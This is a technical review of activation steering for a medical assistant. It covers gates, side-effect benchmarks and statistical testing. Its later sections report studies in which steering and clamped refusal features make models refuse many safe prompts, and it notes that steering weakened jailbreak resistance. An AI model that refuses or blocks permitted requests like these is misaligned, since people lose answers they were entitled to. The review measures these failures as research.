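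A majority vote still assigns every prompt to one of the known classes, even a prompt unlike any of the examples. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) instead measure whether the prompt resembles the contrast data. Each stored activation adds to a support score, and those closer to the prompt's activation add more. The method compares this score with the scores of held-out prompts of the intended kind, and weakens or switches off steering when the score is unusually low. The researchers report that this largely preserves performance on unrelated tasks, whereas several strong methods without such a gate lost substantial accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K.

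This approach suits a caution vector because its contrast pairs are already all medical, so the developer can build the gate without collecting non-medical prompts. An algebra problem should have little in common with those pairs. The hospital story is harder to distinguish from them because it shares some of their content.

### Gates on single dimensions

Even a correctly opened gate usually lets through the entire vector. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add two further gates that decide which of the activation's individual numbers to change. Their formula is

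h′ = h + α g(h) (m_sep ⊙ m_post(h)) ⊙ v

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying number by number, and each entry of m_sep and m_post is 0 or 1.

The separability gate, m_sep, keeps only the dimensions that reliably distinguish the two sets of training examples. Each dimension's score is the probability that a random example of the unwanted behaviour has a higher value on that dimension than a random example of the wanted one. A dimension that doesn't distinguish the two sets scores about 0.5. With 700 examples in each set, the gate keeps dimensions that score below 0.39 or above 0.61. The developer computes the gate once, before the model runs.

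The posterior gate, m_post, fits one bell curve to each dimension's values under the unwanted behaviour and another to its values under the wanted one. It steers a dimension only if its current activation is more likely under the unwanted curve. For example, if a dimension averages 0 in careless replies and 2 in careful ones, with the same spread, the gate would steer it at 0.5 but not at 1.5. Like clamping, this avoids pushing an activation that is already in the right place.

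The team tested both gates on reducing toxic text and on removing concepts such as "football", using Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B. They combined the gates with CAST and with the method from *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS, 2025), which uses a probe to set g(h) anywhere between 0 and 1. For each method, they chose the strength that gave the least toxicity without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering the probability of the correct MMLU answer by more than 3%. The table shows the results on Gemma-3.

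| Method | Toxic continuations | Probability of the correct MMLU answer | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 0.586 | 16.06 |
| CAST | 3.70% | 0.570 | 15.88 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 0.569 | 15.70 |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 0.573 | 15.76 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 0.569 | 16.54 |

The extra gates lowered toxicity with a similar loss of general ability. Most of the reduction in toxicity came from the posterior gate. CAST preserved most of the MMLU score here, which it did not do for the mathematics scores in Sheng's test, but the selection rule excluded any setting with a larger MMLU loss.

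GAPS would need the ordinary gate g(h) to confine a caution vector to medicine. The posterior gate compares careless with careful medical replies, and an algebra solution is neither. Because the solution contains no warnings, it could look more like the careless replies than the careful ones on many dimensions, and the gate would then steer it.

### When most prompts are not medical

A gate with low error rates can still steer many prompts outside its domain if prompts inside the domain are rare. Suppose 5% of an assistant's 10,000 daily prompts are medical, and the gate opens on 95% of those and on 4% of the rest. Each day, it would steer 475 medical prompts and 380 non-medical ones.

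| | Medical | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | 475 | 380 | 855 |
| Not steered | 25 | 9,120 | 9,145 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Of the 855 steered prompts, 380 (44%) are not medical. The gate is still far better than none, because constant steering would affect all 9,500 non-medical prompts. To reduce the non-medical share of steered prompts to 17%, the company would need to cut the rate at which the gate opens on non-medical prompts from 4% to 1%, without missing more medical questions.

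A grid search on balanced data hides this problem. With equal numbers of medical and other prompts, the same gate has a precision of 96% and an F1 score of 0.95. On the assistant's real traffic, the gate's precision is 56% and its F1 score is 0.70. The company should therefore choose the threshold on a sample with the same mix of subjects as its own traffic.

The odds that a random prompt is medical are 1 to 19, so by Bayes' rule an activation must be more than 19 times as likely given a medical prompt as given a non-medical one before the prompt is probably medical. The posterior gate in GAPS assumes equal odds, but Fereidouni and colleagues note that a developer who expects mostly benign text could lower the prior probability of the unwanted behaviour.

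The right threshold also depends on how much harm each mistake does. A needless warning on a recipe is a nuisance, while a missed warfarin question could lead to a bleed. If non-medical prompts outnumber medical ones 19 to 1 and a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless intervention, the two factors cancel, and the gate should open whenever the activation is more typical of medical prompts than of other prompts. If steering causes refusals or wrong answers, a needless intervention does more harm and the threshold should be higher.

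Gate errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly across prompts. A false-opening rate of 4% could mean that the gate never opens on algebra but opens on most pharmacology exam questions. The 25 missed medical prompts may be the ones with the least medical vocabulary, such as "Can I take this with my heart pills?" The company needs the error rate for each kind of prompt as well as the average.

### Prompts that are hard to gate

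None of these studies tested a medical gate on medical fiction, prompts that mix subjects, or conversations that change subject. But the way each gate works suggests where it would fail.

**Mixed prompts.** A user might paste a long email to edit and add, "Also, can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" If the gate averages activations over the prompt, as Lee and colleagues did to build their condition vectors, the email could outweigh the question and keep the gate closed. If the gate opens, the vector also affects the edited email. Their five-category data could not reveal this problem because the instructions to GPT-4o ruled out prompts that combined categories.

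A gate that checks every generated token, as in GAPS, could limit steering to the medical part of the reply. But it may open only after the model has begun its reply with a dangerous answer, such as "Yes, that's fine".

**Conversations that turn medical.** CAST checks only the prompt, so it cannot respond if the model itself brings up medicine, such as by suggesting aspirin in a travel plan. When the user sends a new message, the software can run the check again on the whole conversation. But if the check averages activations, earlier messages about hotels would dilute the medical signal, and a conversation that began with symptoms might keep the gate open after the user has moved on to algebra. Checking only the latest message avoids both problems but loses the context that makes a question like "And with alcohol?" medical.

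**Other languages.** The evidence here is more encouraging, though it does not come from a gate for subjects. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, trained gates that set the steering strength from the current activation:

α = w · h + b

The steering vectors stay fixed, and training adjusts only w and b at each layer. The team combined vectors for nine output languages with vectors for behaviours such as formality and refusal, the latter built from English text alone. Averaged over nine models, gates trained together scored 82.5 out of 100 for producing the right language and behaviour in a relevant reply, compared with 49.6 for constant steering strengths. For Arabic, the scores were 79.7 and 26.5. The gates also worked in six languages absent from their training, including Hindi and Czech.

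These gates reduced general knowledge less than constant steering did. On two Llama models, average accuracy over four tests, including MMLU, was 70.7% without steering, 68.1% with a single gated vector and 62.3% with a single constant one. A caution vector built in English may work in Polish, but it is unclear whether an English condition vector and its threshold would also recognise a Polish question about warfarin, especially when the threshold is as small as 0.012.

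A gate that detects medical subject matter is likely to open on medical fiction, such as a story about a night nurse and a wrong dose. Training data can make this worse. One of the crime-planning prompts in Lee and colleagues' data is a request for "a fiction story" about robbing a museum, so their crime gate learned to treat fiction about crime as crime planning. A company that wants its medical gate to stay closed on hospital stories and exam questions should include both among the negative examples. Adding more prompts of the kinds already in the data would probably not help, since CAST's performance levelled off quickly as the team added examples.

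A developer could also build the gate to detect signs of risk instead of the subject. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) does this with small detectors for false claims and pressure from the user. For the warfarin question, the useful sign is that someone is about to take a drug. The gate would have to distinguish a user who asks "Can I take ibuprofen?" from a character in a story who says the same words.

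## Testing whether general ability and reasoning survive

Steering cannot change the algebra answer while a gate is closed. Once the gate opens, the full vector enters the model and might damage abilities that careful medical answers depend on. A parent who asks how much paracetamol to give a 14-kilogram child needs correct arithmetic as well as a warning. The company therefore has to measure any loss of ability wherever steering acts.

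### General, control and robust specificity

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity into three kinds. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves behaviour closely related to the target, such as refusing harmful requests when the aim is to reduce needless refusals. Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also survives a change in the prompts, such as an adversarial attack. They measure each kind as a difference:

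Δ = m(M′) − m(M)

Here M is the unsteered model, M′ is the steered model and m is a score such as MMLU accuracy. A large negative Δ is a loss. For the medical assistant, the three kinds might look like this.

| Kind | What should stay the same | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| General | Reasoning, knowledge and prose outside medicine | The algebra problem, GSM8K, perplexity |
| Control | Plain, correct replies to medical prompts that need no caution | The enzyme question, the hospital story |
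| Robust | Those same replies when the wording comes closer to a patient's | The enzyme question rewritten as a case about a man who takes warfarin |

Robust specificity means that related behaviour stays intact when the wording changes. For example, the assistant still answers the enzyme question plainly when an examiner writes it as a case history. This is separate from whether the steering effect itself generalises, as it does if the assistant still warns of bleeding when a user misspells "warfarin".

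Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier works on steering. Three measured benchmark performance, five measured only the coherence of the text, and four measured neither. None tested robust specificity.

One of their experiments shows why the distinction matters. They steered models to follow a supplied text when it contradicted what the models had learned in training, and checked whether the models could still answer from memory when there was no text. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steering methods raised the share of answers that followed the text from 35% to between 52% and 57%, while accuracy without a text stayed within 6 points of its original 49%. But when the supplied text was a distractor, such as a sentence about the 1996 basketball champions for a question about 1994, steering lowered accuracy from 46% to between 21% and 25%. A company that tested only the first two conditions would have missed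 this failure.

### Five steering methods on four small models

In their main experiment, Goyal and Daumé steered models to reduce over-refusal, which is the opposite of steering for caution. They compared five methods, three of which appeared earlier: difference in means, a linear probe, and a vector trained by gradient descent. ReFT-r1 combines the objectives of the probe and the trained vector. Partial orthogonalisation finds a direction for needless refusals, subtracts some of its overlap with the direction for justified ones, and removes the result from the model's activations.

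The researchers built each vector from 256 examples and used 500 questions for each test of general ability. They also tried to protect justified refusals, for most methods by adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data. Four of the five methods made all four models answer more harmless requests on both test sets. The vector trained by gradient descent did so only on the set that resembled its training data. On the other set, it lowered the share of requests answered by 21 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B. All five methods weakened the models' resistance to jailbreaks. The table shows the effect on general ability, with each cell giving the change in MMLU and then in GSM8K, in percentage points.

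| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without steering | 55, 45 | 62, 19 | 49, 31 | 29, 0 |
| Difference in means | −7, +5 | −3, −1 | +1, +1 | 0, 0 |
| Linear probe | 0, +2 | −2, −4 | −5, +7 | −1, 0 |
| Vector trained by gradient descent | −8, +3 | −29, −17 | −8, +2 | 0, 0 |
| ReFT-r1 | +3, +6 | −1, −3 | −4, +1 | 0, 0 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | −1, +2 | −2, −2 | +2, +4 | 0, 0 |

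When the trained vector is excluded, MMLU scores fell by just over one point on average. The trained vector did far more damage on Qwen, where it also raised perplexity from about 3.8 to 16. When the researchers used the same method but left the harmful requests out of the training data, Qwen lost only 3 points on MMLU. Including those requests may have caused the damage, because one constant vector then had to produce both answers and refusals. Strength may also have contributed, since the researchers applied this vector to Qwen at strength 3, three times the size at which they had trained it. Its training objective also lacked a penalty for changing other predictions, such as the KL term that kept the bad-medical-advice vector narrow.

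The researchers steered at one layer and one token position because they expected this to disturb other behaviour least, which favours small losses in general ability. The direction of steering may also help, since a vector that makes a model answer more freely is unlikely to stop it answering a mathematics problem, whereas a vector for caution might.

### What 500 questions can detect

Goyal and Daumé report that only the trained vector on Qwen changed general ability significantly. That leaves the losses of 7 and 8 points on Llama-3.1-8B as non-significant, which is surprising for a test with 500 questions. If the two scores came from independent samples, the standard error of their difference would be

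SE = √(2p(1 − p) / n) = √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 500) ≈ 0.031

At the usual 5% level, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points. Both losses exceed that.

The paper does not name its significance test, so the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. A correction for 20 comparisons would raise the threshold to about 9.5 points. A test based only on the variation between the study's three runs would also have little power. Chance probably explains some of the changes, since GSM8K scores rose by as much as 7 points and this kind of steering has no obvious reason to improve mathematics. The losses on Llama are therefore uncertain, but a non-significant result does not show that they are zero.

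A test with a 6-point threshold would also miss about half of true 6-point losses, because sampling error would push the measured loss below the threshold. The true loss would have to be about 9 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 2-point loss with the same reliability would take about 9,700 questions for each model, well over half of MMLU.

The company can do better by giving both versions of the model the same questions and comparing the answers pair by pair. Let b be the number of questions that steering turned from right to wrong, and c the number it turned from wrong to right. McNemar's test uses only these:

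z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose steering changes 70 of 500 answers from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. The score falls by 40 questions, or 8 percentage points, and the paired test gives z = 40/√100 = 4. The unpaired test would give only about 2.5 for the same loss. With 100 changed answers, the paired test can detect a net loss of about 20 questions, or 4 percentage points.

Neither test reliably measures ability in a single subject. If the 500 questions are spread evenly over MMLU's 57 subjects, Professional Medicine has about nine, and one changed answer moves its score by 11 points. The company needs a separate set of several hundred pharmacology questions.

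A gate makes the average even less informative. Suppose steering lowers accuracy by 20 points on questions where the gate opens, and the gate opens on 4% of MMLU questions. The average falls by 0.8 points, which a 500-question test would almost certainly miss. The company should run the benchmark a second time with the gate held open, to measure how much the vector lowers accuracy when it is applied.

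### A 16-point loss on Llama-3.3-70B

Larger losses also occur, including in a larger model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty in one experiment and compassion in another, while a system prompt told the model to do the opposite. Honesty here meant admitting a failure to the person it affected, which somewhat resembles disclosing a drug's risks.

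The team used a logistic classifier to find a direction v̂ of length 1 and a boundary m between, for example, honest and dishonest activations. They then compared three steering methods. In the formulas, ρ is the activation's position along v̂.

Fixed: h′ = h + αv

Target: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m, where s = μ⁺ + ασ⁺

Mirror: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m

The fixed method adds the same vector to every token. The target method moves any token below the boundary to a set position s, calculated from the mean μ⁺ and standard deviation σ⁺ of the honest examples. The mirror method moves each token below the boundary by an amount that grows with its distance from the boundary. The target and mirror methods leave tokens above the boundary unchanged, so each includes a per-token gate.

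The table gives the results at the steering strengths the team selected. A judge model scored responses given under the hostile system prompt from 0 to 100 for honesty and compassion.

| Method | Honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Fixed | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Target | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
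| Mirror | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

The largest loss, 16 points, came from one of the selective methods. Herbster and colleagues trace it to tokens unrelated to honesty. On Llama, the activations for ordinary benchmark questions lay near or below the honesty boundary, so the target method treated them as dishonest.

A small example shows why the mirror method did less harm. Suppose the boundary is at 0 and the honest examples have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With the team's α of 36, the target method sets s to 4.6, so it would move a neutral token at −0.1 by 4.7. The mirror method, with the team's α of 4, would move the same token by only 0.8. An algebra solution could likewise fall on the wrong side of a medical boundary.

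The mirror method kept the most knowledge but raised honesty and compassion the least. Some of its advantage may come from weaker steering, so a fair comparison would tune all three methods to reach the same honesty score.

These losses were hard to see in the replies, which still read well at a strength that lowered the MMLU score by 16 points. The team chose strengths that kept coherence at 90% or more of its normal level. The judge rated the honesty-steered replies between 87 and 89 out of 100 for coherence, compared with 95 for the model with an honest system prompt.

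As steering strength increased, the fixed method's MMLU accuracy under compassion steering eventually fell below 25%, the score expected from guessing. At twice the selected strength or more, its replies also grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. A company that plans to raise the strength later should test MMLU across the whole range it might use.

### Steering one token or all of them

Herbster and colleagues ran these benchmarks with steering on every token, including the prompt. Steering only the reply would have been a milder intervention, but it did much less to restore honesty. With the fixed method, the honesty score reached 38 when only the reply was steered, compared with 75 when every token was.

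The choice of tokens can greatly affect general ability. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to follow a supplied text over the models' own memory. They compared their method, KPI, with an existing one, SPARE. Both add directions from a sparse autoencoder. SPARE can change more than 50 features in one layer and acts on several layers, while KPI changes 8 to 15 features in total.

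The ranges in the table cover all three models and two sets of features for each.

| Test and steered tokens | No steering | SPARE | KPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, last prompt token | 64–70% | 64–69% | 64–70% |
| MMLU, all tokens | 64–70% | 23–30% | 60–67% |
| GSM8K, last prompt token | 38–63% | 32–55% | 33–62% |

With SPARE applied to all tokens, the models stopped answering and produced fragments of web addresses. Part of this collapse probably happened because the team tuned SPARE's strength for a single token and then used the same settings on every token, which has a much larger effect. Lower settings might have avoided the collapse, but KPI's performance fell far less under the same switch from one token to all tokens.

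Steering only the last prompt token left MMLU scores almost unchanged, but SPARE still lowered GSM8K scores by 3 to 10 points. Zhang and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.4 points for MMLU and 1.3 for GSM8K, so an unpaired comparison can detect differences of about 1 point on MMLU and 4 on GSM8K. Five of SPARE's six losses on GSM8K are large enough to detect, but only one of KPI's six is.

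The same study includes a test of control specificity, which used questions where the supplied text agreed with the model's memory. The unsteered models answered at least 99% of these correctly. SPARE lowered accuracy to between 77% and 95%, and KPI lowered it to between 95% and 99%. In some settings, the team used a lower steering strength than the most effective one because it did less damage on these questions.

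### Eleven side effects across 23 methods

Each of these studies compares a few methods at one chosen strength. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including ordinary prompting and fine-tuning as baselines, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They tested most of the methods across a range of strengths. They tried to make the models mention one of 500 concepts and did not steer towards caution. Another model wrote 72 contrast pairs for each concept.

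The team measured 11 side effects. They cover fluency, relevance to the user's instruction, exact instruction-following, language understanding, MMLU, easy problems from MATH, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and needless refusals. The team divided each loss by the range of its scale and took the average:

composite side effect = (1/11) Σ Dⱼ

Here Dⱼ is the loss on measure j, so a composite of 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of the range. A severe loss on one measure can still leave the composite low. If accuracy on MATH fell from 100% to zero and nothing else changed, the composite would be only 0.09.

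For methods with an adjustable strength, a stronger effect generally came with more side effects. One of the most effective methods, A-PSR, learns a direction for each layer and adjusts the strength from token to token. At its selected strength on the 9-billion-parameter model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, with a composite side effect of 0.12. On both models, any activation-steering method that produced a higher concept score than a written instruction also had a larger composite side effect.

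This result depends little on weighting the measures equally. The researchers drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them no other method beat the written instruction on both counts. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, that share dropped to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. Those lower figures are closer to the situation of a company that cares mainly about knowledge and mathematics, and some methods did beat the written instruction on individual abilities.

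Difference in means did poorly. The table shows results on Gemma-2-9B from a separate multilingual test, scored from 0 to 2 by GPT-4o-mini. Each cell gives the English result, then the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 1.08, 1.08 | 0.04, 0.08 | 0.04, 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41, 1.42 | 0.20, 0.27 | 0.10, 0.05 |
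| Difference in means | 0.46, 0.54 | 0.38, 0.67 | 0.14, 0.20 |
| Vector trained by gradient descent | 0.19, 0.17 | 0.70, 0.93 | 0.26, 0.30 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.20, 0.27 | 0.30, 0.44 | 0.23, 0.27 |

Methods that learn the intervention generally had fewer side effects for a given gain, but the plain trained vector was an exception here, as it was on Qwen in Goyal and Daumé's experiment. Steering with difference in means reduced relevance much more in other languages than in English, although it also affected the concept slightly more strongly in those languages. Testing a caution vector only in English could therefore underestimate the damage to answers for a Spanish-speaking patient.

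Small training sets also added variation. On the smaller model, the researchers built difference-in-means vectors from five random samples of 24 examples. The average improvement in a combined score for concept, relevance and fluency was 0.03, while the typical variation between samples was 0.04.

Yang and colleagues found that weak steering with some vectors raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MMLU, which tests an unrelated ability, but the gain disappeared or became a loss when they reversed the vector. Goyal and Daumé's vectors made models refuse less. A vector that makes a model refuse more could therefore affect knowledge differently, even if it is one of their vectors reversed.

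The study probably overstates how much steering would reduce the relevance of a medical assistant's replies. It tested whether methods could insert a concept even where it made no sense, so a successful method would often make a reply less relevant. A bleeding warning, however, is relevant to the warfarin question. The team also applied most methods at layer 20 in both models, about halfway through the larger one but three quarters of the way through the smaller one. Some methods might have done better on the smaller model at an earlier layer.

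### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Yang and colleagues scored MMLU from the logits of the candidate answers, without generating any text. This is quick and avoids formatting problems, but it ignores every other token the model might have chosen.

Suppose the model gives the letters A, B, C and D logits of 5, 3, 2 and 1 on the enzyme question. It gives "I", which could begin "I can't give medical advice", a logit of 0. Steering raises the logit of "I" to 12 and leaves the letters' logits unchanged. The test still records A as the answer and marks it correct. In a written reply, "I" would be about 1,000 times as likely as A to come first, and the student would probably get a refusal.

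Errors also have more chances to accumulate in written answers. Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right 95% of the time, and steering lowers this to 93%. Accuracy on a one-step question falls by 2 points. On a five-step problem where every step must be right, it falls from 77% (0.95⁵) to 70% (0.93⁵). This could be one reason SPARE reduced accuracy on GSM8K but not MMLU when it steered only the last prompt token. A dose calculation that converts weight, concentration and volume is closer to GSM8K because it also takes several steps.

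Some damage appears only in long conversations. Herbster and colleagues had compassion-steered models talk to a simulated user in distress for ten turns. With the fixed method, the share of repeated four-token sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to about 18%, and coherence declined over the conversation. The mirror method stayed stable. A patient who asks several follow-up questions could run into this problem even if the model's results looked normal on all benchmarks that use single questions.

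Tests of written answers have their own weakness, because software has to find the answer in the text. In Goyal and Daumé's study, Gemma-2-2B scored 0% on GSM8K before any steering. It often solved the problems but did not put its answers in the required format. Its zeros in their results therefore cannot show whether steering made it worse at mathematics. When the researchers marked more leniently, the steered and unsteered models performed about equally well.

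### Refusals counted as wrong answers

Most benchmarks also record a wrong answer if the caution vector makes the assistant decline the enzyme question, although the model may still be able to identify the enzyme as CYP2C9. The very low mathematics scores of models steered towards refusal, including the 0% for CAST, could therefore reflect refusals, broken text, lost ability or a mixture of these.

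Suppose the unsteered assistant gets 400 of 500 pharmacology questions right, or 80%. The steered version refuses 100 and gets 320 of the other 400 right. If refusals count as wrong, its score is 64%, which looks like a serious loss of knowledge. If they are excluded, its accuracy is still 80% and there appears to be no loss.

Both figures can mislead, because the refused questions may not be typical. If they were hard, the unsteered model might have got only 20 of them right. It would then have answered 380 of the other 400 correctly, or 95%. Steering would have lowered accuracy on those 400 questions from 95% to 80%, a loss that accuracy among answered questions does not show.

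The company can separate these effects by recording, for each question the unsteered assistant got right, whether the steered one answers correctly, answers incorrectly, refuses, or writes something the marking software cannot read. Scoring the answer letters from their logits as well would help show whether the steered assistant can still identify the correct answer to questions it refuses.

The company's next step depends on why the assistant lost marks. If most of the lost marks are refusals, the company could add exam questions to the gate's negative examples or lower the steering strength. If the assistant gives fluent wrong answers, keeping the gate closed on exams would help students but not patients, whose questions still have to pass through the steered model.

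## Over-refusal and spillover onto other prompts

A needless refusal lowers a benchmark score and leaves a person without an answer the model could have given. Steering for medical caution can mistakenly affect three groups of prompts: harmless medical questions, questions on subjects close to medicine, and unrelated requests. Refusing a harmless medical question is over-refusal within the domain. Any change to replies in the other two groups is spillover, whether it is a refusal, a stray disclaimer or a wrong answer. The four test prompts fall into these groups as follows.

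| Group | Test prompt | Similar prompts | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions that need care | Drug-interaction question | A child's paracetamol dose | A flat refusal that leaves out the warning |
| Harmless medical questions | Pharmacology exam question | "How long does a cold usually last?" | A refusal or a needless referral |
| Nearby subjects | Hospital story | Biology homework on blood clotting, a question about worming a cat | A disclaimer in the middle of the story |
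| Unrelated requests | Algebra problem | A resignation letter | A refusal or a wrong answer |

These mistakes need different remedies. A gate can keep the vector away from the algebra problem but will probably still apply it to the exam question, so avoiding over-refusal on medical questions depends more on the vector and its strength. Spillover onto nearby subjects is sometimes useful. For example, someone who asks whether a limping dog can have ibuprofen needs a warning that the drug can poison dogs.

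### How researchers measure over-refusal

Over-refusal benchmarks use safe prompts that look dangerous. The best known is XSTest, whose 250 hand-written safe prompts use double meanings, figures of speech and harmless settings, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" XSTest also has 200 unsafe prompts, so a model cannot do well by answering everything. OR-Bench, from Cui and colleagues, has about 80,000 prompts made by rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound alarming. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more of these safe prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

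Neither benchmark covers much medicine. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Health-ORSC-Bench*, count no health prompts in XSTest and 93 in OR-Bench.

A refusal rate on safe prompts means little without the rate on unsafe ones. Signal detection theory combines the two into a version of the index d′, which developers also use to choose a layer:

d′ = z(refusal rate on unsafe prompts) − z(refusal rate on safe prompts)

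The function z turns a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A model that refuses 84% of unsafe prompts and 16% of safe ones has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. If steering raises those rates to 98% and 50%, d′ is still about 2, because the model refuses more often but is no better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. For the medical assistant, "unsafe" would mean questions that need a warning, and the company would count warnings instead of refusals.

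### Health-ORSC-Bench

Zhang's team built a benchmark of 31,920 health prompts near the line between safe and harmful. They started with 2,306 harmful requests from seven public datasets and sorted them into seven categories: unqualified medical advice, misinformation, self-harm, drug abuse, mental abuse, breaches of privacy, and biological or chemical harm. They used Kimi-K2, a large open-weight model with few safety restrictions, to rewrite the requests as 39,886 prompts meant to be harmless. They then kept each prompt that at least four of seven moderation models classified as not harmful.

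The team ran 30 models and grouped prompts by how many models refused them. The hardest subset, Hard-1K, contains prompts that at least 10 models refused. The table shows refusal rates on Hard-1K for some of the models, all released in 2025 or earlier.

| Model | All categories | Unqualified medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.1% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5% | 50.9% |
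| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.1% | 43.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 47.6% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 53.6% |
| Meditron-7B | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The selection rule inflates these rates. The subset contains only prompts that at least a third of the models refused, so the average refusal rate across all 30 models must be at least 33%. The rates are useful for ranking the models, but they do not measure how often a model refuses ordinary health questions.

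The benchmark also scores safe completion, which makes it more useful for a caution vector than a simple count of refusals. Grok-4 sorts each reply into one of four classes: no value, safety education, partial answer or full answer. The safe completion rate is the share of replies in the last two:

SCR = (number of partial answers + number of full answers) / (number of replies)

Qwen-Max scored about 70% on Hard-1K. Meditron-7B, a model trained for medicine, scored below 10% even though it rarely refused, so a low refusal rate doesn't mean that a model's answers are useful.

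The formula is looser than the team's description of safe completion, which requires a reply to acknowledge the risk and give accurate information. It counts a full answer as a safe completion even if the answer contains no warning. For example, a reply to the warfarin question that explained at length how to take ibuprofen could count as a safe completion, while "Please ask your pharmacist" might count only as safety education.

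The two scores can also overlap. The team detected refusals by searching for key phrases, so a reply that begins "I can't advise on that, but" and then gives useful information can count as both a refusal and a safe completion. This may explain how GPT-5 refused two thirds of the prompts and still had a high safe completion rate.

Some of the prompts may not be harmless either. One asks for a scheme for "reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story", which sounds like a request to fake evidence of a skin tumour. Fifteen models refused it. Human annotators checked the categories of 196 of the original harmful requests, but they did not check whether the rewritten prompts were harmless. Grok-4 classed some prompts in Hard-1K as malicious.

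The company could run the benchmark with steering on and off and compare the replies prompt by prompt, since doubtful prompts affect both runs. It would also need to test plain questions from patients, because they rarely write about dermoscopy hues.

### Clamping a refusal feature

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) measured refusals of unsafe prompts, refusals of safe prompts and general ability in the same steered model. They used Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that already had extensive safety training, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after the model's sixth layer.

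To find a refusal feature, the researchers asked the model for a manual on making Molotov cocktails. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped candidate features to 12 and measured refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a benchmark that includes disguised harmful requests. Five features raised refusal, and they chose the one with the strongest and most consistent effect. They then clamped it to 10 or 12 on every prompt.

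The comparison methods were a system prompt that told the model to consider safety, and attention steering, which makes the model attend more to that instruction.

| Setting | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58.3% | 6.0% | 21.6% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
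| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 45.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 55.2% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 71.5% | 56.3% | 69.1% |

Clamping the feature made the model more resistant to attacks that built up to a harmful request over several turns. These succeeded 56% of the time without steering, 43% with the feature at 10 and 33% with it at 12. But the model also refused many more safe prompts. At 10, refusal rates on WildGuard rose by 32 percentage points for unsafe prompts and 35 for safe ones. Going from 10 to 12 added another 5 points for unsafe prompts and 28 for safe ones.

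The WildGuard rates give a d′ of 1.8 without steering, 1.6 with steering at 10, and 1.3 with steering at 12. Steering with the feature made the model more likely to refuse and somewhat worse at separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers, so the losses were not caused by refusals being marked as errors. On MMLU, the steered model picked option C far more often than any other. Accuracy fell in every broad category of subjects, including mathematics, and not just in subjects such as law or grim historical events, where a refusal would be plausible. In the company's case, the steered model would answer the algebra problem fluently but get it wrong.

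To test whether refusal itself caused the damage, the team clamped another feature from the same Molotov reply, one that made the model talk about Western philosophy. This could lower benchmark scores even more than clamping the refusal feature. In one reply, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from clamping features this way, not from anything specific to refusal. Poor reconstruction by the autoencoder is an unlikely cause, because the team added back the part of each activation that the autoencoder could not reproduce. They did not find out why clamping a single feature disturbs so much else.

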